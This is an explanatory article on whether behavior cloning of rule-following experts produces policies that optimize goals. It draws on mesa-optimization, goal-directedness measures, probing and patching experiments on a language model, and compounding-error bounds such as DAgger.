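# Does cloning a non-optimizing expert produce a policy that optimizes anything?

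## Rule-following experts, goal-seeking experts and the two ways to train a policy

Behavior cloning teaches a machine a task by example. A computer records which action an expert takes in each situation, and a neural network learns to predict those actions. The trained network, called a *clone*, can then attempt the task on its own. The expert can be a person or a computer program. Many of the programs that engineers clone follow fixed rules without comparing outcomes, such as a game bot built from if-then instructions or a program that steers a robot by keeping it close to a wall. Reinforcement learning (RL), the main alternative to cloning, uses no examples in its basic form. The network tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely.

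A training method determines what a network is scored on, but not how the network comes to score well. We therefore can't infer that RL must produce systems that pursue goals because it uses reward, or that a copy of a rule-follower must be another rule-follower. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training could produce a system that runs a powerful optimization procedure of its own, even if its programmers never intended one. Anyone who clones a simple script to get an equally simple policy has reason to ask whether that could happen here too.

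### What each method trains for

In the standard formal picture, a task runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, the robot (or program, or player) takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, attach a reward r to every step and measure a policy by its expected total:

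J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

The sum inside the brackets is the *return* of one episode. E is the average over everything random, including the starting state and the policy's random choices. Many versions, such as the one in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. The goal of RL is to find the policy with the highest J(π).

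Cloning looks for the policy with the lowest value of a different quantity:

L(π) = E[−log π(a|s)]

Here the average is over the states and actions in the expert's recordings. A step adds nothing to the loss if the network gave the expert's action a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) notes that minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between expert and clone, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two are equivalent because L(π) is the sum of the expert's own randomness and the divergence, and the network can change only the divergence.

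Cloning and RL can favor very different policies, even at a single junction in a maze. Suppose the expert turns right 80% of the time and left 20% of the time, and only the left turn leads out. The clone with the lowest possible loss (about 0.50) also turns right 80% of the time. RL with a reward for getting out would favor a policy that always turns left, which gets out every time. That policy's cloning loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to the right turn, which the expert often took.

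L(π) doesn't depend on the consequences of actions. It contains no reward or next state, so splitting the recordings into separate state-action pairs and shuffling them would leave the loss unchanged. In Foster and colleagues' setup, the learner likewise receives trajectories without rewards, and the expert is an arbitrary policy that may be good or bad at the task.

The difference also shows up in the updates that training makes to the network. Gammelli and colleagues derive the update for a basic form of RL, which adjusts the policy directly. It turns out to contain the same ingredient as cloning, a nudge that raises the log-probability of an action already taken:

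Cloning: average, over the expert's steps, of ∇log π(a|s)

RL: average, over the policy's own episodes, of (return of the episode) × (sum of ∇log π(a|s) over its steps)

The symbol ∇ gives the direction to move the network's parameters. Cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, whether it led to the exit or into a dead end. RL weights actions by the return, and the actions come from the network's own attempts, so the results of those attempts affect training.

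That still does not put a goal inside the RL-trained network. The reward shapes the parameters during training, but after training the network's outputs depend only on its parameters and inputs. A fixed habit that happens to collect the reward satisfies the RL objective as well as a plan would.

### A robot with its hand on the wall

A robot moves through a maze of square cells, using sensors that detect whether the neighboring cells are open. It follows the wall on its right. If the cell to its right is open, it turns right and steps in. Otherwise it goes straight ahead, or left if that way is blocked too, and in a dead end it turns around. Its program contains only these rules, with no map, no record of where the robot has been, and no reference to the exit.

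In a *simply connected* maze, where every wall connects to the outer boundary, this robot always gets out. Following the wall takes it along every corridor the wall borders, so it must reach the exit. But if it starts beside a detached block of wall in the middle of a room, it circles the block forever, even with the exit in plain view. Someone who watched a hundred runs in simply connected mazes could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the robot was looking for the exit.

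A shortest-path planner, by contrast, uses a map. It labels its own cell 0, the open cells next to it 1, their unlabeled neighbors 2, and so on until it labels the exit. Then it traces a route back from the exit by following the decreasing numbers. Detached blocks don't affect this procedure. If someone moves the exit and updates the map, the planner's next step may change at once, whereas the wall follower's next step stays the same because it depends only on the openings around it.

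If the reward is 1 for getting out, with no penalty for time and a long enough episode, the wall follower and the planner earn the same return in a simply connected maze. The RL objective then ranks them equally. With a small penalty for each step, the planner earns more because wall following often explores dead ends. Which program RL favors therefore depends on the mazes and the details of the reward.

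The detached block is a useful test, but a robot can escape it without planning. An old fix, the Pledge algorithm, adds a preferred compass direction and a running total of the angles turned. The robot leaves the wall only when it faces the preferred direction and its turns sum to zero. This rule gets the robot from any starting point inside the maze to an exit on the outer edge without using the exit's location.

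Robots have learned wall following from recorded data. Freire, Barreto and colleagues (2009), in *Short-term memory mechanisms in neural network learning of robot navigation tasks*, treated the task as classifying sensor readings into one of four moves. According to *Wall-Following Robot Navigation Data* (Freire, Veloso and Barreto), a robot with 24 ultrasound sensors circled a room clockwise four times, producing 5,456 readings, each labelled with a move. A network with a hidden layer learned to steer the robot around without collisions. A simpler linear network succeeded only when it also received past readings. None of the labels refers to a destination, so the networks learned only from examples of which move to make in a given situation.

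### Who is doing the demonstrating

What a clone could inherit depends on the expert. The least goal-directed expert moves at random. If it has four equally likely moves, the best clone gives each a probability of one quarter. This clone predicts the expert as well as possible, but wanders just as aimlessly.

Scripted experts follow hand-written rules. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) observe that the expert is typically an algorithm when no human expert is available, and they describe a network that learned factory scheduling by copying a heuristic scheduler. *MimicBot* (2021), an agent for the Bot Bowl game competition, was cloned from scripted agents instead of human players and then trained further with RL.

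A script can serve its designer's goal without computing anything about that goal. The designer of a maze robot chooses the right-hand rule because it gets the robot out, but getting out is not part of the rule. Whether a script is a non-optimizing expert depends on what its code does. A hand-written scheduler that tries several job orders and keeps the one that finishes earliest performs a small search, so it would not count.

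In the 1990s, Sharkey trained neural networks on two hand-coded programs for a mobile robot, described in *Learning from Innate Behaviors*. One program avoided obstacles by reacting only to the current sensor readings, treating obstacles as repelling forces and free space as an attraction. The other found goals by starting from the distance and direction of a target and using the movement of the wheels to update both as the robot drove. Neither script compares alternative routes, but the goal-finder stores the goal's position, while the obstacle-avoider stores no goal.

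Other experts learned their behavior from reward. Foster and colleagues cloned policies that RL had trained to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game. Training selected these policies for high return, but that doesn't show whether they weigh outcomes when they act. One can only find that out by examining the network.

Experts that search are built to weigh outcomes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the usual method. The controller considers many possible sequences of actions, uses a model of the environment to predict the reward from each over the next several steps, adds an estimate of the reward after that, and picks the sequence with the highest total. After acting, it takes a new observation and repeats the calculation. The shortest-path planner is a simpler system of this kind. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes how engineers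 run a slow controller of this sort offline, record its decisions, and train a network to reproduce them. They do this because the network usually responds much faster than the original, and in constant time. A clone may therefore reproduce the results of a search without repeating the search.

### Being optimized for something and optimizing for something

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system *is optimized to do* from what it *optimizes for*, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well because its designer searched through possible designs for one that would, though the cap itself doesn't optimize. They treat plants similarly, as having heuristics that evolution selected, whereas human brains also run their own optimization processes.

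*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through some set of options (actions, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A *mesa-optimizer* is a network that becomes an optimizer through training. The definition depends on the algorithm inside, so good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. One of the paper's examples is tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly by following simple rules.

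A clone of the wall follower results from two rounds of optimization. First, a programmer chose the wall-following rule because it gets robots out of mazes. Then gradient descent adjusted a network's parameters to make it predict the rule's moves. The clone is therefore optimized to predict moves, and its behavior derives indirectly from the programmer's goal of getting robots out of mazes. Neither fact shows that the clone optimizes for anything when it runs.

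The definition is strict, but Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They say that this, together with the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, makes it hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer. They also leave open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to behave as if it had a coherent objective. This is a good reason not to rely on the word "optimizes" alone, since people use it for at least three properties.

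*Fit* is the degree to which a policy behaves as one would expect if it were pursuing some goal, and researchers have proposed formal measures of it. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, any object perfectly "pursues" the objective of doing whatever it does. A goal should therefore count only if it predicts behavior more concisely than a list of the actions would. In simply connected mazes, "get to the exit" fits the wall follower rather well, at least as a description of where it ends up, but it does not fit at all when the follower is beside a detached block.

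*Representation* means that something inside the policy stands for a goal or a plan, and that the policy's actions depend on it. Sharkey's goal-finder represents a goal, because changing its stored distance and direction would send the robot elsewhere, but the wall follower has no such part.

Hubinger and colleagues count a policy as an optimizer only if it *searches*, meaning it generates options, compares them by some objective, and acts on the best one. Of the maze robots above, only the shortest-path planner does this.

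A controller can predict the future without searching for the best action. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, analyzes robot controllers that first predict a future, for example the next few camera images, and then choose an action to go with it. Although this resembles planning, a model trained only on demonstrations predicts the future that usually followed when the demonstrator was in control. Yu proves that under ideal conditions (unlimited data, perfect training, and a model flexible enough to fit), its action probabilities are identical to those of a plain clone. To search, a controller must instead predict what would happen under different possible actions and compare the results.

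Search does not guarantee behavior that suits the environment either. If the planner has a map of the wrong building, it will still compare routes at every step, but it will walk into walls.

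## How to test whether a policy pursues a goal

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. Suppose we give the wall follower 1 point whenever it makes the move its rules prescribe, and nothing otherwise. It then earns the highest possible return in every maze, even while it circles a detached block forever. A policy that moves at random is optimal too, for a reward that is the same whatever happens. So we learn nothing about a policy from the fact that it maximizes some reward. A useful test must either restrict the goals that count or examine the network's internals.

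One way to restrict what counts as a goal is to define goals only over outcomes, not over the policy's own actions. Being at the exit would then count as a goal, but turning right whenever the cell on the right is open would not. Another is to penalize complicated goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) mention both approaches in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and base their measure on the first.

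### Scoring behavior against a goal

The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

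The calculation starts by writing the suspected goal as a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Next we need to predict how a mouse with this goal would behave. We can't assume that it always succeeds, since a clumsy mouse may want cheese too. So for every average utility that a mouse could reach, we take the most random policy that reaches it. This way the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. In this task, these policies all have the same form:

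q(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the predicted mouse flips a coin, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more and more reliably. Finally, we choose the β that best predicts the real mouse and compare that prediction with blind guessing:

MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(a|s) − log(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions in an episode, k is the number of available actions, and E averages over the situations and actions that the policy π itself produces.

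Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Setting β to log 2 gives q = 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches that rate. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50 in natural logs. A blind guesser gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log-probability is 0 and it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

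A policy scores 0, the minimum, if it picks its actions uniformly at random or if its actions cannot affect the goal. The maximum is the sum of log k over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it always takes the one best action, so longer tasks allow higher scores. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since knowing where the cheese is helps predict its moves just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative sign.

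The score also depends on how easily a policy could do well by accident. In a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for goal regions of one to four squares. The score for the environment's own reward was 37.8 with one goal square, but only 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. When they instead searched a large class of utility functions for the one that best predicted each policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies were heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted them better than the environment's reward did. A tester who tries only the environment's reward can therefore underestimate how goal-directed a policy is.

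### Agents, devices and simple goals

MEG compares a goal with blind guessing, but a fixed rule might predict the behavior better than either. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with rules directly. They place a moving object in a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A "device" is a table that gives a move for each combination of the last move and the kind of cell ahead. There are 24 combinations and four moves, so about 10¹⁴ such tables exist. An "agent" tries to reach one of the balloons and takes a best move most of the time. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

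P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Each likelihood on the right is an average over all the agents or all the devices, so a family that could fit almost any behavior gains little support from fitting this one.

The test classified an object that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with a probability of 1.00 after rounding. It gave the same result for an object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classified an object that moved straight ahead and turned when it met a wall as a device, again with probability 1.00. This agrees with what we know about wall-following rules, but the result depends on which explanations the test considers. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say this object "wants to avoid walls", but that was not among the four goals the test considered.

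Their test also concerns the best description of a system, not its mechanism. They give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without search. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A clone of a script is also a long list of weights, but the script itself is a short mechanical description of it.

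Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how a policy is likely to have come about:

G(π) = P(π | optimized for a random reward) / P(π | picked at random)

Another version of the ratio represents simple goals with sparse rewards, where only a few states or transitions carry any reward. Nobody can list all possible rewards, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p that it was optimized, then G = p/(1 − p). They tried this on random decision problems with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less often.

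They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B in two ways, scoring it either on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on one random token per sequence (sparse training). A classifier could tell from the activations which way a model had been trained, even on a second set of math problems. That difference is evidence about goals only if sparse training produces goals, which they assumed. Cloning provides a target at every step, so it is about as dense as training can be. Under that assumption, a clone would look less goal-directed because of how it was trained, whatever it had learned.

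Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue against trying to measure goal-directedness objectively. In their example, the same moves may fit a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the grid contains no cheese, MEG gives every mouse a score of 0, even one that is searching for some. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason not to treat 0.19 as a fact about the mouse alone. It is less of a problem when we compare a clone with an RL-trained policy, because we can score both on the same goals in the same environments, so any difference must come from their behavior.

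### Why a perfect clone scores the same as its expert

MEG depends on a policy only through its action probabilities. Orseau and colleagues' test uses only the recorded moves, and Xu and Rivera define their ratio for a policy's choice of actions in each state. So if a clone matches its expert's action probabilities in every situation, all three measures give them the same score, even if the expert plans its moves and the clone has only memorized them.

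A policy can also get the maximum score for a goal without using any information about where the goal is. In mazes where the way to the exit is always through the rightmost opening, the wall follower never enters a dead end and always takes the shortest path, as the planner does. Suppose the path takes 20 moves, and each move has four options, only one of which is best. For the goal of getting out quickly, the wall follower, the planner and perfect clones of both then all reach the maximum score of 20 × log 4, or about 27.7, although only the planner uses the position of the exit.

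A gap between the MEG scores of an expert and an imperfect clone doesn't prove that the two work differently. MEG averages over the situations that a policy itself brings about. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the starting state and then spend their time in different places. For example, a clone that copies its expert everywhere except at the first junction of a maze may end up in another part of the maze.

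### Changing the environment

We could tell the wall follower from the planner in these mazes by moving the exit to the left of the first junction and updating the map. Only the planner would then turn left. The general method is to find a change that makes the suspected goal and the suspected rule lead to different actions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes may separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behavior only because they were correlated with the true goal in the original environment.

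A policy can fail the test for several reasons. A clone of the planner trained only on mazes with the exit on the right may keep turning right because it had no other examples. It may also represent the exit correctly but be bad at finding the way there. Passing is more informative, though a longer list of rules can pass some tests. The Pledge algorithm gets a robot away from a detached block without using the exit's position, so a test that adds only detached blocks would not distinguish it from a policy that pursues the exit.

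In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several tests of this kind on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls, told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and asked for one move at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. They then mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, as they would have if it had been relying on a habit such as "go right and then down".

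Other changes did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

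Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the goal in the prompt. If so, the model partly pursues the goal square and partly follows habits. Success rates alone would not have revealed this, because the model reached the goal in 99% of the runs with a useless key and no door.

### Reading and changing what is inside

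A probe tests whether a network represents some quantity, such as the direction of the exit. The tester runs the network on many inputs, records its activations, and trains a small classifier to predict the quantity from them. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that quantity. Researchers have used probes to look for plans in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban and for estimates of future reward in robot policies.

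A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned the quantity being probed, because activations preserve much of the input and a powerful probe can compute things that the network never does. For example, if the input is a map with the exit marked, a large enough probe could find the shortest path itself. The result therefore needs a stricter baseline than random guessing, such as the same probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, we have no evidence that training taught the network that quantity.

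Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B's activations encode the layout of the grid. They used a small neural network to predict what was in each cell (a wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position) from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. The network was about 70% accurate, and up to 76% accurate on 11-by-11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached only 39%. The network usually placed the goal near its true location but not exactly on it.

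The researchers then tested whether this blurry map could explain the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded one. This is consistent with a model that pursues the goal using a faulty map, but some of these moves would be right by chance, since two of the four moves often shorten the path in an open grid. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded grid did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which reduces a blurred location to a single cell.

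They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves. To keep the probe from computing a plan itself, they made it output all ten moves at once, so that later predictions could not build on earlier ones. They also varied the probe's size, reasoning that larger probes should do better if the probe were solving the maze, but the largest was not consistently the best. A medium-sized probe predicted the next move with 66% accuracy after the model had reasoned. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Paths through a grid often run straight for several steps, so even predicting the same move five times would be right more than 0.1% of the time.

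Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, we have to intervene, usually by *activation patching*. We run the network on two versions of a task, say with the exit on the left and on the right, and copy some activations from the left-exit run into the right-exit run. If the robot now turns left, the copied activations influence its choice. Random damage can also change a network's behavior, so we should check that the new move suits the left exit, and that patching between two versions that call for the same move changes nothing. The patch should also be small, because copying everything the network computed from its input has the same effect as giving it the other input.

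Arghal and colleagues moved either the goal or the model's position and patched activations between the original and altered versions. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts across three layers. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, as it should have. The all-layer result adds little, since replacing every activation at the grid tokens comes close to replacing the grid. So although probes could decode a map from single layers, nobody has shown that the model uses the decoded information to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread across layers and leave the causal link as an open problem.

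A successful patch would show that a network represents a goal and acts on it, but not that it searches. Sharkey's hand-coded goal-finder would pass this test even though it never compares routes. To show search, an experiment would have to find the options the network evaluates and some internal ranking of them.

### What competence at many goals requires

We can show, without inspecting the network's internals, that some policies encode a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for policies that take a goal as input and can achieve many different goals. A world model here means an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, or how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and that its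 transition probabilities don't change over time.

Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the policy's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could have.

The proof works by offering the policy bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. We let it choose between two goals for ten pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The two goals require different first moves, so we can observe which one the robot picks. "More than 6" is the better bet when r = 6, with a 65% chance, and "at most 7" is better when r = 7, with a 62% chance. A robot that always takes the better bet therefore switches to "at most" at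 r = 7. Someone who knew nothing about the door could infer from this switch that it opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model from the robot's choices.

An imperfect policy reveals its switching points less precisely. Richens and colleagues show that the error in each estimated probability P is at most

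√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a fair coin flip (P = 0.5), a policy with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.075. This bound shrinks as the policy becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

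The original theorem covers only deterministic policies in fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For policies that choose at random, the result requires δ to be below one half, and the guaranteed accuracy is somewhat lower. This extension is useful for clones because they usually output a probability for each action.

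The theorem doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. A network that learned by copying an expert that can carry out many multi-step instructions, and became as capable as that expert, must encode a world model just as an RL-trained network would. But the theorem doesn't apply to a clone of the wall follower, which has no input for a goal. We can't offer it bets, and it does the same thing whatever we want it to achieve. It also follows the same rule in a building where doors open 70% of the time as in one where they open 20% of the time, so we can't tell from its choice of moves which building it is in.

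Accepting goals as an input is not sufficient either. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem establishes that a capable policy contains the information in a world model, but not whether the network uses that information to plan. A clone of a single-task script might also have learned a world model it didn't need, and we could detect it only by examining the clone's activations.

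## What behavior cloning guarantees and what it leaves open

With unlimited data and perfect training, a clone ends up with the expert's own action probabilities in every state that the expert visits. The cloning loss is an average over recorded steps, so we can group the steps by state and find the best probabilities for each state separately, provided the network is flexible enough. This is why the best clone at the maze junction turns right 80% of the time, as the expert does. If a clone turns right there with probability p, its average loss at the junction is

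−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is zero where 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. The same calculation works for any number of actions. States that the expert never visits don't enter the average, so the clone's behavior there has no effect on its loss.

### What a perfect clone earns

If the clone and the expert start in the same state, they choose their first actions with the same probabilities, so they are equally likely to reach each possible second state. The same is true at every later step until the episode ends. The clone therefore stays within the states it was trained on and earns the same average return as the expert. This holds for every reward function, including ones nobody had in mind when recording the expert.

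As Yu points out, the argument holds only if the clone sees everything the expert acts on. Suppose a planner has a map, but its clone senses only the neighboring cells. If the planner turns right at three-way junctions in 70% of mazes, the best clone turns right 70% of the time in every maze, wherever the exit is. Its probabilities are right given what it sees, but it gets out more slowly than the planner. A clone of the Pledge algorithm would have a similar problem if its input didn't include the running total of turns. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a general condition, in terms of a causal diagram, under which cloning can still match the expert's performance.

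Outperforming the expert does not in itself lower the loss. A clone of the wall follower that skipped the dead ends would get out sooner, but its loss would be higher, like that of the policy that always turned left at the junction. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the idea that an imitator might outperform its expert as a common point of confusion, since imitators generally aren't designed to do so. Imperfect clones do sometimes score higher than their experts anyway. By contrast, Yu shows that a controller that compares the consequences of its options can improve on a suboptimal demonstrator if it has an exact model of those consequences.

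### How small errors add up

Real clones make mistakes, and a mistake changes what the clone sees next. A robot that takes one wrong turn may end up in a corridor that appears in none of the recordings. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which may take it even further from what was recorded. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Over H steps, the clone's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

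H²ε

One factor of H arises because the clone can make a mistake at any of the H steps, so the probability of at least one mistake in an episode is at most Hε. The other arises because we know nothing about the clone's error rate after its first mistake, so we have to allow for a cost of 1 at every remaining step, or up to H in total.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the clone makes a mistake in at most 10% of episodes. It can lose up to 100 points in each of those episodes, so its expected loss is at most 10 points per episode. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points, a hundred times less.

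Some tasks come close to the bound. For example, a robot on a narrow ledge might fall off at its first mistake and lose a point for every step from then on. With the same error rate, it would lose an average of 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the loss.

A follow-up paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), includes an example from the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to copy the person's steering from the screen image. The clone kept falling off the track, and recording more laps didn't help. The laps were all much alike, so they showed little about how to get back to the middle after drifting toward the edge.

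### Asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with an ordinary clone. The clone drives, and for every state it reaches, the expert provides the action the expert would have taken there. A new clone then learns from these examples and the old ones together, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take over for some steps, because a poor clone might otherwise fill the data with situations that a better one would never meet.

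Ross and colleagues prove that one of the resulting policies costs at most about

uHε

more than the expert, leaving aside a constant that doesn't grow with H. The error rate ε now refers to the states that the clones themselves reach. The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An expert that gets back on course within a few steps has a small u, so the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In the example above, u = 1 gives 0.1 points and u = 5 gives 0.5. But if the expert can't recover either, u may be as large as H, and the bound is no better than before.

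On the floating track, DAgger collected about one lap of new data per round. The driver it trained almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

In the same paper, one expert was a planner that played randomly generated levels of Super Mario Bros. It had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each action would lead to, while its clone saw only features of the screen and a short history. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from a good distance away and so never showed what to do right next to one. The planner would have simulated a jump from there and found that it worked, but the clone had copied the planner's usual moves without the procedure that produced them. More recordings of the planner didn't help here either. DAgger did, and with it Mario got about 3,000 units into levels that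 were 4,200 to 4,300 units long on average.

Cloning loses less performance when a mistake changes only a small part of the next input. Ross and colleagues also trained a classifier to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. A classifier trained with the correct previous letter identified 83.6% of letters, while one trained with DAgger identified 85.5%.

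Scripts are convenient experts for DAgger because a program can answer any number of queries. But if the clone of a wall follower drifts to a detached block, the wall follower will supply the next move around the block, so DAgger would teach the clone to circle the block more accurately. DAgger increases the number of states in which the clone resembles the expert, but if the expert has no goal, the new examples don't contain one.

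### Longer tasks without more demonstrations

For over a decade, the H² bound was a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that it makes cloning look worse than it has to be. They consider an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, and a clone chosen by log loss from a set Π of candidate policies. After n recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

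J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible return, and |Π| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, 1,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the clone's average return is within 0.14 of the expert's. Episode length doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof uses the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once in an episode, rather than the probability that it departs at each step. Until the first departure the two are in the same states, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, and it can be estimated from recordings of the expert. A departure reduces the episode's total reward by at most R. Log loss suits this argument because its sum over an episode is minus the log of the probability that the clone would have chosen the expert's whole sequence of actions.

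This is consistent with the earlier bound. A clone that errs on 0.1% of steps still goes wrong in almost 10% of 100-step episodes. But with a fixed number of recorded episodes, the error rate per step can fall as episodes get longer, because longer episodes contain more examples. The older analysis combined the worst case for how often errors occur, which requires them to cluster in a few episodes, with the worst case for how much damage they do, which requires each error to ruin a different episode. These two cases can't occur together under log loss.

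If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. The result also assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's and that their number doesn't grow with the length of the task. The second assumption is plausible when one network chooses the action at every step. If no candidate matches the expert exactly and we measure the mismatch per step, the extra factor of H can return. Experts whose actions are partly random are also harder to clone. The error then shrinks as 1/√n, and in the worst case a task with rewards at every step needs a number of demonstrations that grows with H², even if the learner can query the expert.

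Foster and colleagues tested the theory with episodes of 50 to 500 steps, giving each clone the same architecture as its expert so that a perfect match was possible. Clones of a simulated walking robot lost about the same share of the expert's reward at every length, and clones of an Atari player did slightly better on longer episodes. In a third task, the clones were small language models that had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They did worse on longer strings, but longer strings also require a more complicated policy, so the result is consistent with the theory.

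A fixed script is close to the ideal case for this guarantee. It responds to the same input in the same way at every step, and a modest network can often represent its rules. If the clone receives the same inputs as the script and the test resembles the recordings, we have good reason to expect the clone to copy the script's behavior faithfully.

### When actions are continuous

The maze robot chooses among a handful of moves, so its clone can match the expert exactly. But when a robot sets a steering angle, its clone will be slightly off at nearly every step, and even steering 12.31 degrees when the expert steers 12.30 counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner can estimate a smooth function as accurately as one likes and still never match its exact values. Bounds that count mismatches,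 including the ones above, are useless in this setting, so the analysis has to consider how small deviations grow.

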